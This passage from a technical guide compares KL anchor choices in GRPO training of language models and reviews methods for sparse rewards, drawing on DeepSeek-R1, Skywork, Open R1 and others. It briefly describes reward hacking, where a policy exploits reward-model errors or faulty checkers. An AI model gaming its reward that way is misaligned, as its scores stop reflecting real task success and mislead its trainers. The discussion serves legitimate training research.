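| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 0.156 | 63.1% |
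| Two updates per batch instead of one | 0.036 | 62.1% |

The last run kept its anchor, but its entropy collapsed just as far, so a β of 0.0001 was evidently not enough to prevent collapse once each batch was used for two smaller updates. That change doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier, and it's unclear which of these caused the collapse. The run with groups of 8 made only a quarter as many attempts, which probably accounts for some of its loss.

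Pu and colleagues trained each variant once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs. They put the error from evaluation alone at about half a point. The seven-point difference is decent evidence for the anchor, and the collapse in entropy makes it more believable, but a second run might have given a rather different number.

The starting model already completed 22.8% of the test tasks under the same limits on turns and length, so this was not a cold start. The experiment shows that a model can improve greatly with a light fixed anchor, but the anchor's effect when the model almost never succeeds remains unknown.

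### Letting the reference move

When a trainer replaces the reference model with the current policy, the KL divergence drops to zero and the policy can start drifting again at no cost. The closed-form solution shows how much this allows. With the intended penalty, each period between replacements can raise the log-odds of success by up to 1/β. If the policy reaches its optimum in every period, then after m periods

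$$\ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{m}{\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single fixed reference with β/m in place of β. In the running example with β = 0.2, the policy first reaches an optimum of 13%, and replacing the reference once at that point raises the next optimum to 96%. A moving anchor therefore limits how fast the policy drifts but puts no lasting limit on how far it goes.

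The same applies to mistakes. If the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, the next reference contains the exploit, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it. With a moving reference, once the policy has abandoned one of the starting model's ways of solving a problem, the new reference rarely uses it either, so the anchor no longer protects it.

#### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

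The best-known run with a moving anchor is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained its base model directly with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems, using rewards from rule-based checks. It set β to 0.001, sampled 16 responses per question, and replaced the reference every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* notes that performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. The moving anchor therefore can't explain the whole rise.

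The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* explains that the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that renewing the reference on a schedule balances exploration against stability.

For an ideal policy, though, these replacements should hardly matter. A single fixed reference with β = 0.001 already allows the log-odds of success to rise by 1,000, and a behaviour that starts at one in ten billion needs a rise of only 23 to reach even odds. If the replacements helped, they probably did so by reducing the KL penalty that builds up over thousands of tokens as ordinary wording drifts. That is a guess, because DeepSeek did not report a matching run with a fixed reference. The run does show that a model's behaviour can change greatly under a weak, moving anchor.

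DeepSeek instead began training its main model, DeepSeek-R1, with supervised learning on thousands of cold-start examples. The resulting checkpoint, Dev1, followed instructions much better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% against 46.6% on IF-Eval, but it reasoned less well, scoring 59.0% on AIME 2024 against R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start dataset. R1-Zero had also been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and Dev1 none, so the AIME gap doesn't prove that demonstrations hold a model back or that starting from the base model is better. Reinforcement learning with the same β and the same 400-step schedule then raised the model's AIME score to 74.0%.

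The last stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps and added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. DeepSeek had found that more steps on the preference reward could lead to *reward hacking*, where the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. The published settings list no stronger anchor for those steps. DeepSeek seems to have relied on stopping early, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty and a shorter run have much the same effect. The short stage still raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, from 62.1% to 87.6%. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

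#### Replacing the reference when progress stops

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replaced the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed timetable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours, with β set to 0.0001. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

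Training took eight consecutive runs. Towards the end of the first, validation scores became unstable and began to fall. When the team continued that run unchanged, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. When they instead replaced the reference, cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients (which affect the size and direction of later updates) and resumed with the same settings, scores improved again. Compared with the starting model, the final model gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

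Comparing continued training with a reset is the most direct test of a moving reference, but the reset also clears the optimiser's state, which could have restored stability by itself. Later resets are even harder to interpret because the team also used them to add data, penalise responses that failed to end properly, or double the number of attempts per prompt.

The logic puzzles required behaviour that the starting model avoided. The instructions asked for answers between particular tags, but the starting model consistently put them in a LaTeX box, so it failed even easy arithmetic. After training, it scored highly on the easier puzzles, so the anchor clearly didn't prevent it from learning a format it had hardly used. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no real progress, which the team attributed to missing skills or knowledge.

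*Scaling Up RL* gives two reasons for keeping a KL term. The first is that it slows the fall in entropy. In a comparison of GRPO runs, entropy fell early and sharply with β at zero, and more slowly with β at 0.0001. Looser clipping and a bonus for high entropy also helped. The second reason is that the starting model could already reason coherently, which was worth preserving. The paper's reason for the resets is that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, leaving the policy hardly able to change.

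### Training with no reference

The usual argument for training without an anchor comes from DAPO (2025). RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point. A model learning to reason at length normally moves a long way, so penalising that distance works against the purpose of the training. An exact checker also leaves the policy less to exploit than a learned reward model does.

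This reasoning was influential, but DAPO's results don't show how much removing the KL term contributed, because DAPO also loosened the clipping, replaced groups whose responses all earned the same reward, and changed how training treats responses that exceed the length limit. Better evidence comes from teams that varied only the KL coefficient β.

#### Skywork-OR1

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, ran such a test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained in stages, raising the response limit each time. The first stage used β = 0.001. From its checkpoint, they ran the second stage twice, once with the same β and once with β = 0. The reference in both stages was the original distilled model.

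With the penalty on, the policy's KL divergence from the reference fell rapidly towards zero in the second stage as the policy returned to its starting point, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving much. He et al. therefore used no KL term for any released model. One of their runs without the term ran for 2,700 steps and reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025.

The pull is surprisingly strong, since β = 0.001 barely restricts the policy in the closed-form solution. That solution is where training would end up if it followed the objective exactly, but a real run follows noisy estimates. The reward's gradient changes direction from batch to batch and weakens as the model masters its training problems. The penalty's gradient is small but points roughly the same way every time. Common optimisers also rescale each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so a small,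 steady gradient can move the policy a long way. This would explain the result, though He and colleagues did not test it.

Two details of the set-up limit the conclusion. Both versions included a separate bonus that kept entropy from falling below 0.2, so the comparison could not test the main benefit that the anchor had in the CANOPY and NVIDIA experiments. It also compared only an old reference with no reference. He and colleagues did not try replacing the reference between stages, which NVIDIA's team did with a smaller model from the same family. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that dropping the KL term mainly suits base models that have had no supervised training, but the Skywork model had received the same kind of supervised training as NVIDIA's. The age of the reference and the tenfold difference in β therefore seem better explanations for the different outcomes.

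#### Open R1

*[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (lewtun, 2025) compares three kinds of anchor on one task. It is a log from Open R1, Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and describes training Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 Big-Math problems in runs of roughly 600 steps.

With a fixed reference, responses grew out of control midway through training. Most runs used a β of 0.001, and even then the KL divergence eventually rose sharply. Replacing the reference every 100 steps reduced the problem. Training was most stable with β set to zero, which surprised the team, who had expected an unanchored model to ramble more.

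Judging by the log, responses cut off at the length limit seem to have caused the trouble, and excluding them from the loss helped. GRPO's k3 term can also produce very large updates, which may have made it worse. Setting β to zero removes these updates.

Stable training did not guarantee a better model. In a later run with β at zero, rewards kept rising while scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 rose and then fell. Removing the easier training problems or switching to a dataset closer to the tests reduced the decline. The team attributed it to a mismatch between training and test problems, not to the missing anchor. These were short, exploratory runs that lewtun presents as a work log, so they are best read as a warning that setting β above zero is not automatically safe.

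#### Agents that use a terminal

Recent work on agents, whose attempts are longer and span many turns, has mostly dropped the reference model. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks through the command line. In their main run, they trained Qwen 3.5 9B for up to 500 steps with β set to zero. The model's score rose from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 49.4% to 65.6% on the easier Terminal-Bench Lite.

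Lambert, a co-author of the paper, describes the comparison behind that choice in a lecture. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe, as its supporters would expect, but it also lowered the reward, so the team left it out. The lecture doesn't give the value of β or the size of either effect.

The collapses had other causes that a reference model could not fix. Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after 300 steps. More reliable infrastructure could be enough to let training continue smoothly to 1,000 steps, and larger groups and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer also helped. Lambert reports that training was stable below five turns per attempt and became increasingly unstable past ten. He attributes the damage in such runs to drift between the policy and the version that generated the samples, which a penalty on distance from the starting model doesn't address.

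Two large open-weight models of 2026 follow the same approach. By Lambert's account, GLM-5's training dropped the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Both instead limit drift from the sampling policy by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the current and sampling policies. These recipes show that training without an anchor can produce capable models, but they provide less evidence about whether a light anchor would have made those models better or worse.

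A policy trained without a KL penalty does not necessarily keep drifting from its starting point. Lambert presents as a healthy example a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model in which β was zero throughout. Over about a million attempts, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose for a while and then fluctuated.

### Reshaping the penalty

Instead of keeping the usual penalty or removing it, a trainer can change what it penalises. This is appealing for rare behaviour, because the ordinary KL penalty discourages the one change the trainer wants.

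**Reversing the direction.** RAPO replaces the usual penalty with the *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), the direction that GRPO's k3 term already follows for each token. For a success rate that rises from p0 to p, the least it can cost is

$$p_0\ln\frac{p_0}{p}+(1-p_0)\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p}$$

In the running example, reaching 90% incurs a forward penalty of at least 2.3 nats, compared with 5.9 nats under the usual penalty. If the behaviour starts at a probability of one in ten billion, the forward penalty is still 2.3 nats, but the usual one rises to 20.4. The forward penalty becomes large only as the last failures disappear, reaching 6.9 nats at 99.9%.

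Unlike k3, a true forward penalty on whole responses needs responses generated by the reference model. It also pushes the policy to keep producing whatever the reference produced, including its mistakes. This is sensible when the old behaviour is worth keeping, but wasteful when it is wrong.

**Changing the reference distribution.** A trainer can also change the distribution that the policy is kept close to, as SAGE does. Suppose the starting model succeeds half the time when its prompt includes a hint. A new reference could mix the model's distributions without and with the hint, weighted 90% and 10%. In the running example, this reference succeeds 5.1% of the time instead of 0.1%. The minimum KL divergence needed for a 90% success rate falls from 5.9 to 2.4 nats, and the best policy at β = 0.2 succeeds 89% of the time instead of 13%.

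A reference that gives the target behaviour higher probability reduces the KL penalty for learning it, but the policy still has to find the behaviour, because training samples responses from the policy and not from the reference. If a trainer has a hint good enough to reshape the reference in this way, using it to generate attempts would usually help more.

**Leaving the success rate free.** *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* aims for a penalty that gives correct answers room to grow. The split of the KL divergence into three terms, which gave the least cost of success earlier, suggests how one could work. Its first term measures the change in the success rate itself. Dropping that term leaves

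$$p\,\text{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi^+_{\text{ref}})+(1-p)\,\text{KL}(\pi^-\|\pi^-_{\text{ref}})$$

where the superscripts mark the distributions among successful and failed responses. A policy can now go from 0.1% to 90% for free, as long as it makes all successful responses more likely in equal proportion. It pays only for narrowing. In the earlier example with two methods of solving a problem, a policy that reaches 90% using only the rarer method pays 2.1 nats.

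This penalty does what most people want from an anchor on a verifiable task, since it preserves variety without resisting improvement. But it relies completely on the reward. If a checker accepts a wrong answer, the penalty treats that answer as a success and lets its probability rise freely. Early in training, if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, there is also little information about how much successful responses vary.

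A trainer can also keep the ordinary penalty and vary its strength, β, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Lambert traces the idea to the 2017 PPO paper, which doubled or halved β to control drift from the sampling policy. Later work on constrained reinforcement learning used controllers that also respond to how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing.

Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, has since removed its version, and that the Allen Institute's open-instruct code uses a constant 0.05. A KL target for a rare behaviour must also allow for incidental drift, which is hard to predict for long responses.

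The figures for these redesigned penalties apply to ideal policies. The Skywork result shows that training can depart far from the ideal, so a small test against β = 0 is worth running before adopting any of these penalties.

### Why the results disagree

Four differences between the experiments could account for most of the conflict. The evidence for them is uneven.

#### Fresh and repeated data

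Pu and colleagues argue that recipes without an anchor succeed because they have plenty of fresh problems, whereas an agent that practises the same few tasks over and over will narrow unless something holds it back. The number of attempts per task varies enormously between runs:

| Run | Tasks available | Attempts per task | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMAX, 9B | 13,565 | About 9 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 208,000 | About 26 | Moving, β = 0.001 |
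| CANOPY on software repair | 5,639 | About 47 | Fixed, β = 0.01 |
| CANOPY on AppWorld | 90 | 2,880 | Fixed, β = 0.0001 |

These averages follow from the published batch sizes, group sizes and step counts. The TMAX figure leaves out silent groups, which its trainer discarded.

AppWorld is the extreme case, and removing the anchor did measurable harm there. That fits the argument, but nobody has tested the argument directly. A direct test would train the same model on a small and a large pool of tasks, with and without the anchor, and check whether the anchor helps less with the large pool.

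The software-repair run fits this pattern less well. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 260 steps, about three passes through the tasks, and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 31.3% to 47.9%. They chose a β a hundred times larger than in the AppWorld run, even though their tasks were far fresher. Freshness was therefore not the only factor in their choice, though the large β may have been unnecessary, since they report no unanchored run for comparison.

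#### How far one can trust the reward

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used number puzzles to test the effect of the reward source directly, on a small scale. Adding a KL penalty did not make the learned reward work, so the experiment is stronger evidence for dropping the anchor when the check is exact than for relying on it when the check is poor.

Programmatic checks can also be wrong, and several of these projects had serious errors in theirs. The Open R1 code at first gave full marks whenever it could not parse the reference answer. A language model used as a judge flagged 76% of the original TMAX tasks as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. After the team repaired or dropped faulty tasks, the trained model scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, up from 59.8%. In AppWorld, server crashes counted as agent failures. After Pu and colleagues fixed this and other faults in the environment,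 runs reached 73% to 74%, whereas similar runs had stalled near 47% before.

These repairs made about as much difference as the anchor did in any of the experiments, or considerably more. The first day is therefore probably better spent checking a sample of rewarded and unrewarded attempts by hand than tuning β.

#### The length of the run and the age of the reference

A reference that is harmless at the start can hinder learning later. In Skywork's second stage, an old reference pulled the policy back, and NVIDIA's training began to progress again after the team replaced its reference. In Open R1, replacing the reference every 100 steps worked better than keeping it fixed. This is the best supported of the four explanations because three teams found the problem with different models, although NVIDIA also reset the optimiser, which complicates its result.

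CANOPY kept its reference fixed throughout its AppWorld run without visible harm, but the run had only 90 updates. R1-Zero replaced its reference every 400 updates, so by that measure CANOPY's reference was never as old as the ones R1-Zero replaced. The number of updates is only a rough guide, because learning rates and batch sizes differ, but it suggests that the two anchors differ less than the labels "fixed" and "moving" imply.

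#### What happens to silent groups

The KL term still acts on silent groups, so keeping them gives the penalty more weight, as He and colleagues point out. This is partly why they drop such groups from their batches. In the running example, discarding silent groups and sampling until the batch is full makes the anchor 63 times weaker relative to the reward, even though β hasn't changed.

NVIDIA's team and Ivison and colleagues also discard silent groups, but CANOPY keeps them. By the end of the AppWorld run, the average training reward was 0.997. If every task had that success rate, only about 9% of groups of 32 would contain a failure. At the same β, the anchor would then be about 11 times as strong relative to the reward as in a recipe that drops silent groups. This may be why a β of 0.0001 was enough to matter. It would also explain why the anchored and unanchored runs separated only late,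 when most groups had become silent.

That account follows from the formulas, but no team has yet tested it by varying β and the treatment of silent groups together. Even so, it makes little sense to copy β from another project without also copying its rule for silent groups.

### A starting choice for each situation

The table gives a first setting to try. In every case, a short comparison with β at zero takes little compute relative to a full run. Entropy and scores on held-out tasks will show problems that don't appear in the training reward.

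| Situation | Anchor to try first | Evidence | When to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker and plenty of fresh tasks | None | Direct comparisons in Skywork-OR1, Open R1 and TMAX, each in its own setting | Entropy collapses, or held-out scores fall while the reward rises |
| Exact checker and a small pool of tasks, each visited dozens of times | Fixed, with β around 0.0001 and one update per batch | One ablation in CANOPY; the role of repeated data is an inference | The KL divergence falls back towards zero and progress stops |
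| Long run that has stalled under a fixed anchor | Replace the reference with the checkpoint that scores best on held-out tasks | NVIDIA's resets, which also cleared the optimiser's state; Open R1 | The policy has learned an exploit, which a new reference would protect |
| Learned reward model | Fixed, or a short run with independent checks of quality | Experiments on reward model over-optimisation; DeepSeek's 400-step limit | People's judgements stop improving while the reward model's score rises |
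| Agent with many turns and samples from older versions of the policy | None, with a limit on drift from the sampling policy | TMAX ablation; practice in GLM-5 and Kimi K3 | Collapse persists after fixing the infrastructure |
| Exact checker, rare behaviour, and a need to keep varied solutions | A penalty that leaves the success rate free | Calculation for ideal policies | It does no better than β = 0 in a small test |
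| No successes in the pilot | Any, since the anchor is not yet the obstacle | Arithmetic of silent groups | Successes begin to appear |

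## Getting the first successes when the model almost never succeeds

When every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, whatever the value of β and however the trainer normalises rewards. Removing the KL anchor lets the policy move more freely but doesn't give it a reward signal to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from such training, describes a run on a task far too hard for the base model, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

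A trainer can get the first successes by sampling more attempts or by raising the success rate. In the running example, only 1.6% of groups of 16 are informative. That share rises to 15% at a success rate of 1%, 56% at 5% and 81% at 10%. A remedy that gets the model to succeed about one time in ten is therefore enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning can take over from there.

### A graph search with zero reward

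The most direct study of training from zero reward is the path-finding experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh. Each puzzle is a star-shaped graph whose branches lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes and names the node at the end of one branch. The model must write out the path from the centre to that node, which it can find by following branches one at a time in its written reasoning. The puzzle needs no outside knowledge, and its difficulty is easy to adjust. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each.

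Prakash and Buvanesh started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which made five attempts per prompt, with β at 0.001, and earned a reward only for the correct path. They ruled out supervised training so that they could test methods designed for sparse rewards. As expected, plain Dr. GRPO never earned a reward on the hard graphs. The three more elaborate methods also failed, for different reasons.

VinePPO assigns credit to each step of a response by estimating the chance of success before and after it. The step's advantage is the change in that estimate. Here, each estimate came from letting the policy continue three times from that point. Every continuation failed, so every estimate and every advantage was zero.

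**Dense rewards.** Rewarding Progress scores steps in a similar way, but a second model, the *prover*, writes the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero step advantages roughly 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, but the policy still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suggest that the provers probably behaved too differently from the policy. This failure is the most informative of the three because the policy did have a signal to learn from.

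**Diversity.** Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to succeed at least once in N attempts. If f is the probability that an attempt fails, the method weights failures by

$$g^-=\frac{N\,(1-f^{N-1})}{1-f^N}$$

which approaches N − 1 as f approaches 1. With N = 8, as in this experiment, the weight on each failure approaches 7, although Prakash and Buvanesh capped it at 3. With no successes to reinforce, the update only pushes responses away from what the model has written, and the text degenerated. Starting β at 0.1 and lowering it gradually to 0.001 kept the text stable but produced no successes.

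All of these methods worked on the easy version, which has three branches of three nodes. Prakash and Buvanesh also ran the two step-based methods for about five times as long as the others on the hard graphs, in case they were just slow to learn.

Plain Dr. GRPO did work when half of the training data was medium-sized graphs, with five branches of five nodes. The model then solved about 85% of hard graphs. A model trained on medium graphs alone already solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the improvement came from a search procedure that carried over to larger graphs. At a success rate of 65%, 88% of groups of five are informative.

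Some easy graphs didn't help. When the easy half had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches in the easy half had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. An equal mixture of all four sizes worked, which is useful when you can't tell in advance which easy examples will help.

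The study covers one small model and one family of artificial puzzles, and it tested only equal proportions. Its remedy also needs an easier version that the model can sometimes solve. The results on real mathematics problems are less encouraging.

### More attempts at the same prompt

Making more attempts is the natural first thing to try because it requires no new data. Before using the extra compute, it helps to check that the failures are real. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short length limit can cut off solutions the model would have completed, which makes an easy problem look impossible.

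A low sampling temperature can also hide successes. Prakash and Buvanesh sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours tokens that are already likely. If a model must choose between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 0.6 lowers the second to about 0.05%. A solution that requires choosing the less likely token once therefore becomes about 20 times rarer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 keeps that token at 1%, but it also causes more careless errors in long responses.

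If successes really are rare, the large groups required by the coverage formula take a lot of compute. In the running example, with responses of 2,000 tokens, the model writes about two million tokens per success. For a behaviour that starts at one in a million, it would write two billion, so another remedy will almost certainly take less compute.

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, tested whether larger groups help GRPO when successes are rare. Small transformers, trained from scratch, had to output eight binary tokens and earned a reward only if all eight were correct, so a random policy succeeds about 0.4% of the time. The final error rate was about 19% with groups of 4 and 20% with groups of 8. It fell to 9.2% with groups of 16 and 4.4% with groups of 32, then rose to 5.6% with groups of 64. As Kaddour notes, a larger group both finds more successes and gives each lone success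 a larger advantage, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Qu and colleagues tested several ways to make extra attempts more adventurous. They collected mathematics problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens for each. GRPO without a KL anchor eventually found solutions to about 6% of these problems. (The starting success rate on those was presumably low but not zero, since 128 failures only put it below about 2.3%.)

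Adding an entropy bonus did not make more problems solvable, even with a KL penalty to restrain it, and neither did raising the upper clipping limit. Both changes sharply increased entropy, but the attempts became no more successful. Training directly on pass@k gave worse results as k increased. If the success rate of a single attempt is zero, pass@k is also zero, so there is still nothing to reinforce.

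### Easier instances and curricula

A *curriculum* orders training from easier tasks to harder ones, while mixing trains on all of them at once. Both rely on the model learning something on the easy tasks that raises its success rate on the hard ones. Suppose the running example has an easier version that the model solves 20% of the time, so about 97% of groups of 16 are informative. If practice on that version raises the success rate on the original task from 0.1% to 5%, the share of informative groups on the original task rises from 1.6% to 56%.

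That transfer is not guaranteed. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 of their hard problems together with 256 easier ones, which it already solved about 30% of the time. Early in training, the model solved more of the hard problems than it did when trained on them alone, but it levelled off at a lower total. When the easier problems were ones it already solved about 60% of the time, it solved even fewer of the hard ones.

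They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which learning on tasks that already earn rewards slows progress on the rest. This fits the earlier calculation for groups of 16, in which a prompt with a 50% success rate got an average update about 125 times as large as one with a 0.1% success rate. When both prompts share the same parameters, the easy one largely determines how those parameters change.

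In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one substantially. An equally easy but closely related problem slowed it much less. This probably explains most of the disagreement with the graph study. One search procedure solves star graphs of every size, whereas two mathematics problems with similar success rates may have nothing else in common. A good easy instance needs the same method as the hard one, which a trainer can't determine from a success rate.

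The least compute-intensive way to find out whether easier instances help is to train on them for a while and then repeat the pilot on the hard task. In the graph study, this would have shown the success rate rising from zero to about 65% before the model trained on any hard graphs. If the success rate on the hard task hasn't risen, more easy data of the same kind is unlikely to help.

### Starting from partial solutions

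Another way to make a task easier is to start the model partway through a correct solution. The oldest version of this idea for language models is the *reverse curriculum*, which *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) borrowed from robotics and games. Training begins near the end of a demonstration, where the model has little left to do, and the starting point gradually moves back to the beginning.

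Suppose success in the running example takes three correct decisions in a row, each with a probability of 10%. If each stage of a reverse curriculum trains one decision to 90% reliability, the stages look like this:

| Where attempts begin | Success rate at the start of the stage | Informative groups of 16 | Average attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two correct decisions | 10% | 81% | 10 |
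| After one correct decision | 9% | 78% | 11 |
| At the original prompt | 8.1% | 74% | 12 |

The three first successes take about 33 attempts in total, compared with 1,000 for the whole task at once. With ten such decisions, they would take about 170 attempts, compared with ten billion. These figures assume the ideal case, in which a skill learned from one partial solution also works from whatever the model writes by itself.

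Xi and colleagues found that moving through the stages in order caused sharp drops in performance at each transition, so they mixed all the starting points. They trained Llama2-7B with PPO after a supervised stage and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy was 41.6% after supervised training, 44.7% after ordinary PPO, 47.7% with the stages in order and 50.5% with mixed starting points.

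They also varied β, the strength of the anchor. The 50.5% accuracy came with β at 0.05, and it fell to 46.6% with β at zero and 44.1% with β at 0.1. Removing the small reward for wrong but numeric answers reduced accuracy to 44.6%, so this partial credit mattered slightly more than the anchor did. The model already solved over 40% of the test problems when reinforcement learning began, so these results provide little evidence about a cold start.

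#### Reusing rare successes

A reverse curriculum needs correct solutions, which a model that almost never succeeds rarely produces. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) get them by sampling from the starting model until it succeeds once on each problem. This takes 1/p0 attempts on average, where p0 is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. They cut each solution off at several points and have the model continue from each prefix, as well as answer from the original prompt. Their method, PrefixRL, updates the model only on the tokens it writes after the prefix.

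In the running example, the search takes about as many attempts as ordinary GRPO needs for each informative group. If a prefix raises the success rate to 20%, each informative group then takes about 16.5 attempts, so by the second one the search has practically made up for the attempts it used. This saving applies to the prefixed problem, though, and the model improves on the original prompt only if what it learns with the prefix carries over.

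What the model learns from prefixed problems seems to carry over surprisingly well. Setlur and colleagues found that training only on these problems improved accuracy on the original ones, even though the model never practised their opening steps. The model didn't simply copy the approach in the prefix, and it could learn to reject a poor strategy in it.

The main experiments used a Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned long reasoning from another model, on problems where even 512 attempts rarely produced a success. Even with the initial search counted, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute of the strongest alternative, which was supervised training on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Final accuracy was more than 45 percentage points higher on the original training problems and 12 points higher on AIME 2025. Prefixes written by a Qwen model also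 worked, so the solutions don't have to come from the model being trained.

On the example problems that Setlur and colleagues plotted, accuracy stayed near zero until the solution prefix included a key idea, and then jumped. A prefix that stops just short of that idea doesn't help, and one that goes far beyond it leaves the model little to learn.

#### Using someone else's solution

When the model never solves a problem, the solution has to come from elsewhere. Qu and colleagues used solutions written by people or taken from another source. For each problem, they tried prefixes of the solution at several evenly spaced lengths and chose the shortest from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts included the prefix.

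With this method, the model solved about 10% more of the hard problems, counting a problem as solved if the model was likely to succeed at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose on AIME 2025 and another competition set, where the best single-attempt score was 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model.

Qu and colleagues also tested why the skill transfers. Their normal instruction asked the model to study the partial solution and continue it, while a second version told it not to repeat or paraphrase any of it. The second version made the guided problems easier but reduced success on the original ones. Their explanation is that a model that goes back over the early steps also practises reasoning it could have reached without help. If it only continues from the hint, it may not learn how to get from the original prompt to the point where the hint ends.

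### Hints that shrink as the model improves

A fixed prefix can become a crutch. One solution is to withdraw it on a schedule, but a schedule takes no account of which problems the model has learned. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ADHint*, instead set the length of each hint by the model's current success rate without one. Leaving out a small random term, the share of the solution that the model sees is

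$$w=w_{\max}\,(1-\bar r)$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the unhinted attempts. With w_max at 0.2, the running example starts with a hint covering almost 20% of a solution. The hint shrinks to 10% when the model succeeds half the time and disappears when it always succeeds. When Zhang and colleagues used a schedule instead, entropy rose sharply late in training and the run collapsed.

They also show that hinted and unhinted attempts should be in separate groups. Suppose the model attempts the running example eight times without a hint and always fails, then eight times with a hint and succeeds four times. The mean reward over all 16 attempts is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, including all eight unhinted ones. In their own group, the unhinted attempts would all have had advantages of zero. Pooling therefore trains the model away from everything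 it writes without a hint, even though those attempts all earned the same reward.

When Zhang and colleagues pooled hinted and unhinted attempts, rewards kept rising for the hinted ones and collapsed for the unhinted ones. ADHint rescales the advantages according to how well each kind does on average. In the example, this reduces the unhinted failures' advantages to zero.

Across six benchmarks that combine images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 58.6% with ADHint and 56.5% with GRPO, a modest gain. Four earlier methods that also learned from outside solutions did worse than plain GRPO, averaging between 26% and 52%. Zhang and colleagues had to reimplement some of these methods and scored the last checkpoint of any run that crashed, so the comparison may understate how well they work. Plain GRPO also did well from the same starting model, so this was not a cold start. The experiment is therefore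 better evidence of how hints can go wrong than of how much they help when a model almost never succeeds.

ADHint also trains the model to reproduce some of the hint's tokens, which makes it partly supervised learning. PrefixRL and the method of Qu and colleagues use the prefix only as context.

### Supervised training or distillation first

The most common remedy is to train on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with its cold-start data. This works even when none of the model's samples succeed. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a video model that almost never traced a fully correct path through a maze. Applying a version of GRPO directly gave poor results, so the model was trained on demonstrations first.

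In the running example, if training on demonstrations raises the success rate to 10%, 81% of groups become informative. Using the supervised model as the new reference also reduces the minimum KL divergence needed to reach 90% success from 5.9 to 1.8 nats.

However, a small set of demonstrations can leave the model with little variety to explore. Setlur and colleagues found that supervised training on the solutions they had collected raised single-attempt accuracy but quickly reduced entropy. After about 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, pass@64 was falling. When Qu and colleagues used human-written solutions, long supervised training made the model memorise them, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or that of the solutions.

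How harmful supervised training before GRPO looks depends on the measure. When Zhang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model always choose the most likely token, its average score was 44.3% with supervised training followed by GRPO, compared with 56.5% with GRPO alone. The supervised start was slightly ahead, at 58.5% against 57.2%, when they sampled eight responses and averaged the results.

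#### Starting accuracy can mislead

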